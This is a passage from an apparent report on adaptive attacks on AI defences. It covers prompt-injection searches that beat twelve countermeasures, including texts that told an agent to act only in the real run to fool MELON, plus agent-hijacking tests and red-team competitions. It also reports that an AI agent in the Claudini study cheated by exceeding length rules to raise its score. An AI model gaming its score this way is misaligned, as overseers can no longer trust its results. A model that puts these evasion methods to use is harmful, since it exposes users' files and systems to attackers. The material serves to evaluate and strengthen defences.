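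In the reinforcement learning attack, a language model writes an attack, receives the response and a score, and tries again, up to five times per session. A training algorithm then adjusts the attacking model's weights so that it writes high-scoring attacks more often. The researchers also gave this model the part of each paper that explains how the countermeasure works.

In the search method, Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote promising earlier texts, another model scored the new versions from 1 to 10, and the best ones went back into the pool. The search needed no access to the weights and could send up to 800 queries per scenario. The fourth method was a competition between people.

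### What the search achieved

The researchers ran the search on AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks in which an agent uses tools such as email and calendars and reads material that an attacker may have altered. The table shows attack success rates and, in the last column, the share of users' tasks that the agent completed.

| Countermeasure | Static attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search, GPT-5 Mini | Tasks completed, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
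|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 47% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 69% | 73% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 81% | 39% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 49% | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 75% | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 56% | 59% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 71% | 58% |

The static attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, with or without a countermeasure. The search succeeded 75 per cent of the time, so someone who tested only with the static attack would wrongly conclude that the model was safe without any protection.

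Nasr and colleagues report that static attacks on Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching succeeded as little as 1 per cent of the time, while the search succeeded more than 95 per cent of the time. The 1 per cent figure appears to come from Spotlighting combined with MetaSecAlign, a model already trained to resist planted instructions. Against MetaSecAlign alone, static attacks succeeded only 5 per cent of the time, but the search succeeded 96 per cent of the time. On Gemini, Spotlighting did little even against static attacks, reducing their success rate from 30 to 28 per cent.

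PIGuard resisted the search best on Gemini, but it cut the share of tasks completed from 74 to 39 per cent. The texts that got past the filters often looked like routine office notes, which a filter can't block without also blocking genuine ones.

MELON runs the agent a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's. If the agent takes the same action in both runs, the instruction to take it probably came from the material the agent read. On a Llama model, the search succeeded 76 per cent of the time when the attacking model had no description of MELON. When the researchers supplied one, the attacking model wrote texts instructing the agent to take the harmful action only in the real run, and the rate rose to 95 per cent.

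Reinforcement learning did equally well on other sets of tests. It succeeded 98 per cent of the time against RPO and every time against Circuit Breakers and StruQ. Against Data Sentinel, it redirected a model from one classification task to another with more than 80 per cent accuracy, about the same as without protection.

Automated attackers can also get misleadingly high scores. In the StruQ test, the attacking model raised its score by repeating a string many times, which revealed nothing about the countermeasure. The researchers therefore checked all the successful attacks by hand.

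### Five hundred human attackers

More than 500 people took part in the competition, which offered $20,000 in prizes. It had 40 challenges with ten models and five countermeasures. Competitors could watch each agent's reasoning and actions but didn't know whether the agent had any protection. Shorter texts earned more points, so competitors had a reason to keep improving attacks that already worked.

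The competitors beat every challenge. On 29 scenarios that the search had also attempted, the competitors together succeeded in all of them, while the search succeeded in 69 per cent. This comparison favours the competitors, because many of them could try each scenario while the search ran only once. Of the three people who attempted all 29, the best succeeded in 75 per cent and the other two did worse than the search.

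Most individual submissions failed, and judged by the share that succeeded, MELON did better than the other results suggest. With Gemini 2.5 Pro in reasoning mode, 11.1 per cent of submissions worked without MELON and 0.4 per cent with it. At those rates, an attacker would need an average of 250 independent attempts instead of nine, which matters if each failure might raise an alert. With Spotlighting, the share of successful submissions against Gemini 2.5 Flash rose from 28.8 to 43.7 per cent, though competitors may have reused texts that had worked on the unprotected version.

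### How much the attackers' advantages mattered

Nasr and colleagues gave the attackers large computing budgets to find out whether anyone could break each countermeasure, however much computing power it took. Few real attackers have that much, but many of the attacks did not need it. Against Gemini with Spotlighting, half of the successful searches took 14 queries or fewer. Protected versions of GPT-5 Mini were harder to beat, with medians between 38 and 110 queries, and many searches against them failed. The researchers expect that a larger budget would defeat these versions too, but they did not test this.

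The attackers' feedback is less realistic. The search had access to the agent's output and, for filters, a confidence score. An intruder who plants text in a company's log usually sees neither, unless he practises on his own copy of the product. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) includes this kind of attacker in its tests of web-browsing agents. He prepares web pages using one agent and then tries them on another that he can't query.

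The results can't be used to rank the twelve countermeasures, because the researchers tested them on different tasks. They also chose the countermeasures for variety rather than at random, so nobody can infer what share of all published countermeasures would fail. They left out designs such as CaMeL, which five of the researchers had helped to develop. A CaMeL agent makes its plan before it reads any planted text, so the attack would have failed in most of the scenarios. The study is therefore evidence against relying on models to recognise or resist hostile text, but not against limiting what an agent can do.

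Other researchers have found similar gaps with different attackers. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) cites a study in which Zhan and others bypassed eight countermeasures against indirect prompt injection, each more than half the time. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compares the best static attack on each of several countermeasures with the best adaptive one, using an attacker who can't see inside the model. The adaptive attacks raised the average success rate from 21.7 to 41.8 per cent on a small Qwen model, and by 11.5 percentage points on a Llama model.

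An adaptive attacker also needs enough attempts. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li tested AI attackers that change their approach after seeing an agent's response. The attackers' success rate on the first attempt was between 0 and 1 per cent, so a test that stopped there would make the agents look almost immune.

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an attacker that revised its strategies over hundreds of rounds and made more than 20,000 attempts to extract secrets from nine set-ups. Every countermeasure that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only one that didn't fail was ordinary program code that checked each answer before the user saw it, with no leaks in 15,000 attacks. Such code can search an answer for a known password, but it can't easily tell whether an agent was wrong to call an alert harmless.

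### The same failures in image recognition

Research on image models had shown the same pattern years earlier. In 2017 Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten methods for detecting adversarial images. In 2018 Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine countermeasures from one conference and broke seven, six of them completely. Those seven made the gradient hard to use but did not remove the weakness it would have revealed. In 2020 Tramèr and three colleagues broke thirteen more, although the designers had tried to test them with adaptive attacks.

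Carlini, Athalye and colleagues concluded in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) that few attempts to withstand adaptive attacks had succeeded. Carlini worked on all of these studies and the 2025 one, so they are not independent. Researchers also have less reason to publish an attack that fails. Even so, each successful attack shows that a particular security claim was wrong.

Nasr and colleagues argue that testing got worse when researchers turned to language models. Many reused fixed lists of prompts or ran standard attack programs without adapting them to the countermeasure. Attacking a language model well also takes more work than attacking an image model. A short program such as projected gradient descent breaks most image countermeasures better than any person could, while skilled people often still do better than programs at attacks on text.

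Some designers have since changed their tests. *Mitigating Indirect Prompt Injection via Instruction-Following Intent Analysis* (2025) adapts its attacks to every countermeasure it compares. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train a separate attacker for each target model.

But researchers use "adaptive" to mean different things. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) reports two adaptive tests of a system against jailbreaks. One adds standard prompt-injection phrases to known jailbreaks, which is close to a static test. The other repeatedly replaces words to evade the part of the system that compares prompts with known attacks. More prompts evaded that part, but the system's overall detection rate improved, possibly because the new wording weakened other features of the attacks.

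### More papers, but few new kinds of attack

Hinton counts more than 1,000 papers on adversarial AI in 2019 and more than 1,500 in 2020, but doesn't explain the counting method. The 2019 figure may be too high or based on a broad definition, because a page by Carlini (2018), last updated in November 2019, gives "1000+" as the total for all years. That total covers only adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool a model. Carlini's list had 13,697 entries when it stopped in September 2025, according to Waseda University's *New pages*.

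Waseda University continues the list with a program that selects papers resembling the earlier entries. It found 2,806 between 15 September 2025 and 1 September 2026, about eight a day. This is nearly twice Hinton's rate for 2020, though the counting methods differ. August 2026 had 226 papers, slightly below the monthly average, so there is no sign of a late surge.

These totals include countermeasures and surveys as well as attacks, and many of the attacks are variants of older ones. For example, some of the August papers apply evasion, poisoning and prompt injection to new targets. They describe camouflage clothing that hides people from detectors, poisoned documents for retrieval systems and a sheet of paper that hijacks a robot.

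MITRE's ATLAS catalogue gives another measure of growth. It contained 30 techniques and 15 case studies in October 2021 (MITRE ATLAS, 2021), and 66 techniques and 33 case studies in October 2025 (MITRE ATLAS, *Updates*, 2025). *MITRE ATLAS explained*, a page by the security company Vectra AI, gives 84 techniques for November 2025. Attackers are unlikely to have invented 18 techniques in a month, and the total also depends on how quickly people submit and edit entries. MITRE (2026) has made it easier for outsiders to propose them.

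Since October 2025, ATLAS has also graded the evidence for each technique. A technique is "feasible" if it has worked in research, "demonstrated" if it has worked in a red-team exercise or on a realistic system, and "realized" if an attacker has used it in a real incident. Testers can use these grades to decide which techniques to try first.

Some of the new entries describe attacks that were not possible before. In October 2025, MITRE added techniques for poisoning an agent's memory and changing its configuration, neither of which applies to a program without memory or tools. *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques* (Sundar, 2026) reports more techniques from incidents involving OpenClaw, an agent that can act without constant supervision. New kinds of attack therefore seem to appear mainly when developers give AI systems new abilities, while variants of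 known attacks appear all the time.

Variants of known attacks were enough to defeat the twelve countermeasures. The search included encoded text, other languages, unusual formats and fake system messages, and Nasr and colleagues noticed no completely new strategy. A test result can therefore become unreliable even if nobody invents a new kind of attack.

### AI agents that improve attack algorithms

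AI can now help find better variants. In *Claudini* (2026), AI agents, mainly Claude Opus 4.6, improved the algorithms that search for attack texts. The agents started with 33 published methods and their results. In each round, an agent wrote a new algorithm, ran it and used the score to plan the next one. The score measured how unlikely the target model still was to produce the output the attacker wanted.

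One target was an OpenAI model that checks whether messages are safe. The best existing method got 47.5 per cent of 40 dangerous requests past it, and Claude's best algorithm got 80 per cent past. The other main target was the 70-billion-weight version of MetaSecAlign. Claude developed its algorithm on three unrelated smaller models by trying to make them output random strings. The algorithm then succeeded on all 50 test instructions for MetaSecAlign, compared with 82 per cent for the best existing method after automatic tuning. The attack only had to make the model print a particular word, which is harmless.

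The agents mostly combined published methods and adjusted their settings, and the researchers saw no fundamentally new algorithm. The agents did much worse without the library of earlier methods. In one run, Claude exhausted its legitimate ideas and began to cheat, for example by using longer attack texts than the rules allowed. This improved its score in training but didn't help with new requests.

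The algorithms require the target's weights, so they don't work directly on a model that a supplier keeps on its own servers. They are more relevant to open-weight models like the one Hugging Face used for its investigation. The researchers want every new countermeasure to be tested against at least this kind of automated attack. *Claudini* cites a 2025 benchmark that suggests agents can't yet replace human experts. The best agents broke only 21 per cent of real countermeasures for image models, compared with 75 per cent of simplified exercises.

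### What a proof can guarantee

Hinton writes that researchers have found no countermeasure that a specialised attack can't overcome. Proven guarantees are an exception, but only for the input changes the proof covers. For example, the non-negative spam filter's guarantee covers added words but not replaced ones.

For images, the best-known method is randomised smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter put into its usual form in 2019. A program makes many copies of a picture $x$, adds random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every pixel, classifies each copy and returns the most common answer. Let $p$ be the probability that the model $f$ gives answer $A$ for a noisy copy. If an attacker changes the picture by $\delta$, then

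$$\Pr[f(x + \delta + \text{noise}) = A] \;\ge\; \Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{\|\delta\|}{\sigma}\right).$$

Here $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$, and $\|\delta\|$ is the length of the change, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. The bound follows from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which also describes the best possible membership inference test. After a small change, the noisy copies look so much like those of the original picture that no model can treat the two groups very differently. Answer $A$ keeps its majority as long as the right-hand side is above one half, which means

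$$\|\delta\| < \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

This guarantee holds for any model and any attack, but it covers only small changes. With brightness on a scale from 0 to 1, $\sigma = 0.5$ and $p = 0.9$, the limit is $0.5 \times 1.28 = 0.64$. Both attacks in the earlier example exceed this limit, so the guarantee doesn't cover them. The invisible attack changed each of 10,000 pixels by 0.02, which gives a length of $0.02 \times \sqrt{10{,}000} = 2$. The patch changed 400 pixels by 0.5, which gives a length of $0.5 \times \sqrt{400} = 10$.

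An engineer could raise the limit by adding more noise, but the noise also hides the object. To cover a length of 2 with $p = 0.9$, $\sigma$ would have to be 1.56, more than the whole range from black to white. Few models could still recognise an aircraft in such a picture 90 per cent of the time.

Smoothing also takes a lot of computing time, because the program has to estimate $p$ from samples. If all $n$ copies receive the same answer, the engineer can be 99.9 per cent confident that $p$ is at least $0.001^{1/n}$. The limit is then about $2.46\sigma$ with 1,000 copies and $3.81\sigma$ with 100,000, an increase of only 55 per cent for a hundred times the computation. Even at 1,000 copies per picture, a drone's video at 30 frames a second would require 30,000 classifications a second.

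Some methods for text delete words at random instead of adding noise, and come with a proof that the answer stays the same if an attacker changes only a few words. But an intruder who controls a log field or a document can often write much more than that. Researchers are still trying to extend such guarantees. The August 2026 titles on Waseda's list include certified countermeasures for robots and for systems that retrieve documents.

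The gap between what engineers can prove and what users need also matters for regulation. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be resilient against attack. The University of Edinburgh's *Why AI is still a fragile and vulnerable technology* argues that this sets "an impossibly high bar" if "resilient" has its ordinary meaning. A more practical rule could require suppliers to state which input changes a system withstands, and whether they have proved this or only tested it.

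## Tests that are repeated with new attacks

In January 2025 the body that is now NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published results from testing one AI agent against two sets of attacks. The best standard attack succeeded 11 per cent of the time, compared with 81 per cent for the best attack written for this agent's model.

### Old and new attacks on Claude 3.5 Sonnet

CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes tests of a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that Anthropic released in October 2024. The testers ran it in AgentDojo, the set of simulated tasks that Nasr and colleagues later used to search for attacks. AgentDojo has four environments: an office suite, a travel service, the messaging program Slack and a bank. CAISI counts the agent as hijacked if it completes the attacker's task.

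The new Claude resisted the standard attacks much better than the previous version. CAISI then worked with red-teamers from the UK AI Security Institute to write attacks specifically for this model. The team developed them on a random subset of the user tasks in the office environment and tested them on other tasks, so it could not tailor the attacks to the test cases. The new attacks also worked in the other three environments.

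Someone who repeated only the old test would have concluded that Anthropic had nearly solved the problem. But the 81 per cent doesn't show whether the new Claude was safer than its predecessor, because CAISI gives no figure for the new attacks on the older version.

The standard tasks also left out some of the worst things a hijacked agent could do, so CAISI added several, which the agent frequently carried out. These included downloading and running a program from an untrusted address, sending all of the user's cloud files to a stranger, and writing a personalised phishing email to everyone the user has a meeting with.

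### Why the number of attempts matters

CAISI picked five of the attacker's tasks and tried each attack 25 times. The tasks ranged from sending a harmless email to copying the user's five largest files, deleting the originals and demanding a ransom. The average success rate was 57 per cent for a single attempt and 80 per cent after repeated attempts.

That increase is surprisingly small. Suppose every attack had a probability of 0.57 on each attempt, independently of the others. The probability of at least one success in $k$ attempts would be

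$$1 - (1 - 0.57)^k,$$

which is already 82 per cent for two attempts. With 25 attempts, fewer than one case in a billion would hold out. About a fifth did, so some cases must have been far harder to break than others. If the attack succeeds with probability $p_i$ in case $i$, the average over $n$ cases is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(1 - (1 - p_i)^k\Big).$$

Cases where the attack works almost every time raise the average success rate for a single attempt, but repeating the attack adds little in those cases. If an attack works one time in ten, the probability that all 25 attempts fail is $0.9^{25}$, or about 7 per cent. For a fifth of the cases to withstand all 25 attempts, the attack's success rate must have been below one in ten in at least 14 per cent of all cases.

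According to CAISI, attempts to steal files seldom succeeded, but the agent often ran the malicious program, which could give an attacker control of the user's computer. The average does not show this difference, so CAISI recommends also looking at the result for each task.

Attackers also succeed more often against newer models when they have more attempts. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) gives figures for models available in July 2026. Attackers hijacked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 3.1 per cent of the time with one attempt and 20.0 per cent of the time within 15 attempts. For Claude Opus 5, the figure within 15 attempts was 2.0 per cent. GPT-5.6 Sol's figure would have reached 38 per cent if all cases had been equally hard, so it was also easier to hijack in some cases than in others.

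### A public competition against 13 models

A small team can overlook attacks that other people would find. Gray Swan, a company that sells security tests for AI, invited the public to attack 13 models over three weeks and offered $40,000 in prizes. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* that 464 people made 271,588 attempts and succeeded 8,648 times, hijacking every model at least once.

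The UK institute and several developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Amazon, helped design the scenarios, so companies had a say in a test of their own models. CAISI contributed to the methods of analysis, according to its *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*.

The competition had 41 scenarios, in which agents used tools, wrote programs or operated a computer through its screen. To score, an attack usually had to make the agent do something harmful and not reveal it in its final answer. In one scenario, an email assistant marks a message about an urgent contract deadline as read and leaves it out of its summary. Competitors could see the whole conversation in advance and knew which action they had to cause. A real attacker rarely knows that much, but may have more than the single turn that the competition allowed.

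Success rates ranged from 0.5 per cent of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent against Gemini 2.5 Pro. The competitors found a successful attack in 13 of 37 scenarios for Opus and in all 37 for Gemini. The reported rates leave out four scenarios from a trial round. The competitors kept succeeding at a roughly constant rate until the end, so they did not seem to be running out of ideas.

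These percentages are far lower than CAISI's 81 per cent mainly because CAISI reports its best finished attack, while Gray Swan counts every attempt, including beginners' efforts and first drafts. Dziemian (2026), in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*, argues that even 0.5 per cent is serious because an agent may process thousands of outside inputs a day. That holds only if many of those inputs contain attacks as good as the competitors'. A better reason for concern is that an attacker can send the same agent many messages. Results from *AgentCanary* (2026), a test framework for agents, also point to persistence and scale, rather than success at the first attempt, as the main danger of indirect prompt injection.

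After the competition, Dziemian and colleagues tried 2,679 of the successful attacks on every model. The attacks worked 2.5 per cent of the time on Claude Opus 4.5 and 53 per cent of the time on Qwen3 VL, an open-weight model. Attacks that had succeeded on Opus in the competition worked on each of the other models 44 to 81 per cent of the time, but there were only 44 such attacks. None of the attacks that had succeeded on Qwen in the competition worked on Opus. One template used the pretence that the agent was in a simulation with a control panel. With only small changes, it worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models.

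The researchers also tried the collection of attacks on Gemini 3 Pro, which had not been in the competition. Of these attacks, 16 per cent succeeded against it, compared with 45 per cent against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google may well have made the newer model safer, but nobody had designed any of these attacks for it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had also looked much safer than its predecessor until a team wrote attacks for it.

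Dziemian and colleagues planned to repeat the competition every quarter with new scenarios and models. It ran again, through August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes an open-weight model from Reflection AI.

### SABER and the testing of military vehicles

Testing an autonomous vehicle in the field requires a test range, a vehicle and a crew. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, started a programme called SABER in 2025 to build a red team for this work. According to the programme's web page, DARPA's *SABER*, the team is needed because nobody has practically demonstrated attacks on AI in operational settings, so the security risks of AI on the battlefield are largely unknown.

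DARPA's call for proposals, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), sets out plans for two nine-month exercises. In the first, the red team attacks a self-driving off-road vehicle and tries to reduce its average speed. In the second, it attacks drones on reconnaissance and strike missions and tries to make the missions fail. Each exercise has four week-long experiments, in months one, three, six and nine. In the first experiment, the team uses only existing tools, which gives a baseline for the new methods it brings to the other three.

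The team can place objects in the vehicle's path, disturb its sensors or break into the computers that store its training data. The attack has to work through the AI, so the team may change the model's weights to make the vehicle turn the wrong way, but may not take over the steering directly. Nathaniel Bastian, the army officer who manages SABER, says in SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* that earlier work focused too much on the model and neglected the sensors, data links and development process around it.

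The call does not promise the red team passwords, ready-made backdoors or model weights in advance. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) adds that the experiments will compare white-box, grey-box, black-box and "hidden-box" access. Hidden-box presumably gives attackers even less access than black-box. The comparison would be valuable because RAND compared levels of knowledge only for attackers who could edit the picture files.

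DARPA measures the red team's effectiveness as

$$R = \frac{1}{\theta_P P + \theta_T T + \theta_C C}.$$

$P$ is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance, and $T$ and $C$ are the time and cost of the attack on a scale from 0 to 1. The weights $\theta$ add up to 1 and set how much each of the three counts. The target is for $R$ to be 40 per cent above the baseline by the last experiment.

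The red team could reach that target without doing any more damage. Suppose all three weights are one third and the baseline is $P = 0.8$, $T = 0.6$ and $C = 0.7$. The average is 0.7, so $R$ is about 1.43. If the team halves the time to 0.3 and cuts the cost to 0.4, the average falls to 0.5 and $R$ rises by 40 per cent to 2, although the vehicle still drives at 80 per cent of its normal speed. A cheaper attack is a real threat because an enemy can use it more often, but a commander deciding whether to send the vehicle out needs the three numbers separately. DARPA may also change the weights between the exercises, which would make it impossible to compare the values of $R$ for vehicles and drones.

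Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reports that BAE Systems received one of the contracts, worth $3.9 million, in February 2026. Kitware (2026), an American software company, announced another in May, worth $4 million over two years. The company is developing physical attacks and will take part in field tests.

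No results from the exercises appear to be public. DARPA told applicants to expect a start in November 2025 and a first exercise from the fifth month to the thirteenth. Given the dates of the contracts, that exercise probably continues into 2027. Much of what the red team learns may stay secret, because participants need a security clearance and DARPA must approve every publication.

According to DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025), the exercises are meant to be more than one-off checks. But the team attacks each type of vehicle for only nine months. Lasting benefit depends on whether other parts of the Pentagon, such as its office for operational testing, take over the tools and keep using them.

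SABER also leaves out generative AI, so it will not test the agents that the US Army wants for defending its networks. Yet an Army official quoted in *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won’t run up token costs* (2026) fears that vulnerable agents would enlarge the Army's attack surface.

### What a renewed test has to contain

A useful retest starts with attacks designed for the current system and its countermeasures. People can write these attacks, as CAISI's team did, and AI models increasingly can too. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) finds that more capable models are better attackers. Google's Gemini 4 Argon, for instance, was better than weaker models at rewording planted text so that the target did not treat it as suspicious. Testers who use an older model to write attacks will therefore underestimate what current attackers can do.

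Testers should also keep a fixed set of old attacks, because otherwise they can't tell whether a result changed because of the system or because of the attacks. Let $r(v, a)$ be the success rate of the attacks $a$ on version $v$ of a system. The difference between two yearly tests is then

$$r(\text{new}, \text{new}) - r(\text{old}, \text{old}) = \underbrace{r(\text{new}, \text{old}) - r(\text{old}, \text{old})}_{\text{change in the system}} + \underbrace{r(\text{new}, \text{new}) - r(\text{new}, \text{old})}_{\text{change in the attacks}}.$$

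For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the change in the attacks made a difference of $81 - 11 = 70$ percentage points. The change in the system had the opposite effect, which someone who saw only the two yearly totals would have missed.

A fixed test set is most useful for checking small changes to a system. Reflection AI compressed the weights of its Beam model in two ways so that it would run on less hardware, then tested all the versions with the same conversations and scoring. The original refused or deflected 88.9 per cent of harmful requests, and the compressed versions 88.5 and 89.7 per cent. These figures are good evidence that compression did not weaken the safeguards against those requests, but they do not measure how the safeguards would handle new ones.

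The scoring also has to stay fixed. In *INFUSE* (2026), a set of tests for indirect prompt injection, a language model judged 19.6 per cent of attacks successful, while automatic checks counted 15.4 per cent.

A report of a success rate should also state what the attackers knew, how many attempts they made and how much time or money they spent. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by the research organisation FAR.AI, measures effort by estimating how much an attacker would have to pay for a jailbreak that reliably gets a model to help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The estimated price differed more than a hundredfold between four leading models. For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, FAR.AI's testers found no such jailbreak below an estimated $14,000. An organisation can compare that price with what its own enemies could spend, and $14,000 is very little for a foreign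 intelligence service.

The clearest reason to test a system again is a new version of its model, because a model that has improved in other respects may not be more secure. In *INFUSE*, attackers hijacked OpenAI's GPT-5 in 26.3 per cent of runs, the newer GPT-5.4 in 12.6 per cent and the small GPT-5-Nano in 8.4 per cent. New tools or permissions should also lead to a retest, since they give an attacker new targets. So should new sensors on a vehicle, or retraining on pictures from the field.

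Some reasons to repeat a test come from outside the system. In Gray Swan's competition, attacks transferred between models, which suggests that an attack that works on a very robust model will often work on weaker ones. Operators should therefore try such an attack on their own agents as soon as they hear of it. Testing on a fixed schedule is also useful, because a supplier can change a model on its own servers without its customers noticing.

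### Cost, comparability and proof

Repeated testing is expensive for vehicles, but it need not be for language models. Gray Swan's prizes came to about 15 cents per attempt, not counting the company's staff, the computing and the competitors' unpaid time. CAISI's staff spent several days repairing and extending AgentDojo, then published their improvements for others to use.

Simulation can make physical tests cheaper. *A perspective on civilian-to-defence research transfer to SDD* (2026), a white paper on software-defined defence, recommends continuous testing in which a program searches a simulator for conditions, including deliberate attacks, that make a system fail. It argues that this costs far less than discovering the failures in the field. But RAND's patches worked on a computer and failed in the desert, so simulators are better used to choose which attacks to try outdoors than to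 replace outdoor tests.

Critics can also object that changing the attacks makes results hard to compare, as has happened so far. Zou, in *Current State of AI Agent Security*, reports that an earlier Gray Swan competition produced one violation in every 25 conversations, or 4 per cent. In the later one, 3.2 per cent of attempts succeeded. The lower rate may not show progress, because the models and scenarios were different and the later attacks also had to stay hidden from the user. Conley and Chang (2026), in *Proprietary Problems*, a report from the network company Cisco, found that even the ranking of models changed when attackers had several turns instead of one. A fixed set of attacks would have allowed at least a partial comparison, and giving attackers the same budget each year would allow a better one.

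Developers may also train their models to recognise the attacks in a test. Gray Swan gives them the attacks on their own models for this purpose. The next model could then do well in the old test but still be easy to hijack, like several of the countermeasures that Nasr and colleagues broke. Dziemian says Gray Swan therefore holds back part of the data, and only the British and American institutes receive all of it. This helps until the attacks leak or someone reinvents them, which is another reason to write new ones for every round. A red team can also specialise too much. If SABER's team spends nine months with one vehicle, it may become expert in that vehicle's faults, but DARPA has said it wants attacks that work on a variety of systems.

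The objection that tests prove nothing is correct in the strict sense. For Claude Opus 4.5, competitors found no successful attack in 24 of 37 scenarios. They made about 12,000 attempts on this model, or roughly 320 per scenario if they spread them evenly. When all of $n$ independent attempts fail, a tester can be 95 per cent confident that the true success rate $p$ is below the value for which

$$(1 - p)^n = 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

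With 320 attempts, the upper limit on the attack success rate is about 0.9 per cent. This limit applies only to attempts like those already made, and a new method can have any success rate.

New attacks can make a test result out of date, which is an argument for giving each result an expiry date. Nobody can prove that a language model that reads security logs is secure, so an organisation that refuses to rely on tests has to do without the model or use it without knowing its weaknesses. By repeating tests, the organisation can at least learn which tasks are easiest to hijack, and therefore which permissions to remove first.

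### What the law requires

Existing rules mostly require new tests when a product changes rather than when attackers find a new method. Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to resist evasion, poisoning and similar attacks as far as is appropriate, and to perform consistently throughout their lives. These duties do not apply yet. Once they do, suppliers will have to repeat a system's official assessment after a substantial modification. The Act sets no schedule for testing an unchanged system against new attacks, although suppliers must keep reviewing its risks. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must already run adversarial tests that reflect the state of the art, which is the closest the Act comes to requiring tests with new attacks.

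Most AI systems used for defence fall outside the strictest rules of the EU AI Act. The Act excludes AI that serves exclusively military, defence or national security purposes. Under its recitals, components used solely for cybersecurity do not count as safety components of critical infrastructure, so a spam filter or intrusion detector will not usually be high-risk.

Britain has no general AI law. The government's voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) advises developers to treat a major update as a new version and repeat the security tests. The Ministry of Defence has its own directive for military AI, JSP 936.

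No general US federal law requires companies to repeat security tests of AI. The 2023 version of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires further testing of autonomous weapon systems that change after their first operational tests, including through machine learning. The directive does not cover autonomous tools for operations in computer networks, such as the Army's agents.

A duty to test also achieves little if nobody has worked out how to do it. The US military tests its systems against ordinary cyber-attacks in a series of established phases. In slides for SABER's applicants, Bastian (2025) wrote that no such phases existed for attacks on AI. He added that no part of the Pentagon had proper guidelines for certifying an AI red team, and that there was no test range for combining physical, digital and cyber attacks.

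## What the cases share, and how far attackers use these methods

The five kinds of attack differ widely in what the attacker has to control and how much he has to spend.

| Attack | Access needed | Cost | Where it has worked | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disguising spam or malware with harmless content | The product's scores, or a purchased copy | A few people's time and the price of the product | Two commercial products | Partial: suppliers can hide scores and retrain, but other additions may work |
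| Hiding vehicles from image recognition | A surface the camera can see and, in the tests, the model's weights | A printed patch and outdoor trials | A 2026 field test, but not RAND's desert trial; no confirmed use in war | Retraining once someone discovers the pattern; other sensors |
| Extracting training data | Permission to send queries | 200 dollars for over 10,000 passages from ChatGPT | Commercial chatbots | Partial: differential privacy limits leaks but lowers accuracy |
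| Poisoning data or altering files | Web pages that developers collect, or write access to a file or package | 250 documents, if they reach the training data | Backdoors in laboratory models; malicious packages in real attacks | Hashes reveal altered files, but nobody can be certain of removing a trained backdoor |
| Planting text for an AI assistant | Any log, email or file the assistant reads | One message or file | Microsoft 365 Copilot, in researchers' hands; real malware contains such text, with unknown success | Suppliers can close single routes, and operators can limit permissions |

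Text reaches a model exactly as the attacker wrote it. A web server's log stores an intruder's sentence unchanged, and a spam filter receives the same words that the spammer tested beforehand. But the printer, sunlight, haze and camera lens all change a printed patch before it reaches the model.

Attackers also lose much less when a text attack fails. A spammer whose message bounces can send another a second later, while an army whose patch fails may lose the aircraft carrying it. Attackers can also send a sentence that works to a million targets for almost nothing, but they need a separate patch for each vehicle.

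Some attacks that use text are less convenient. Someone who posts poisoned comments may wait a year for a developer to train on them, and never learns whether the comments got past the filters. Planting text for an assistant to read is cheap and quick, and attackers can easily rehearse it on a copy of the assistant they have bought, so they have most reason to use this method.

### How Hinton put the question

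Hinton's 2023 Alan Turing Institute article, subtitled "Coming of age or overhyped?", opens with an imagined intelligence analyst. The analyst's software misses a squadron of enemy fighters because coloured patches on the jets fool it.

Hinton then explains why this would be hard. The viewing angle changes. The attacker also often doesn't know how large the target will appear in the picture, and so can't tell how strong the pattern has to be. Designing a new pattern for each target is too expensive unless the target is very valuable. If the attacker probes the defender's model, somebody may notice.

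Hinton calls such attacks "inherently brittle" and thinks that well-designed models can withstand most of them, although he also writes that a specialised attack can overcome any countermeasure. Both claims can be true, because a change by either side often defeats the other's current method. The side that can change more easily has the advantage, and with text this is usually the attacker.

His doubts mostly concern cameras and moving objects, and he mentions large language models only in passing. An intruder who writes a sentence into a log faces none of the obstacles he lists.

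### The case for a strategic danger

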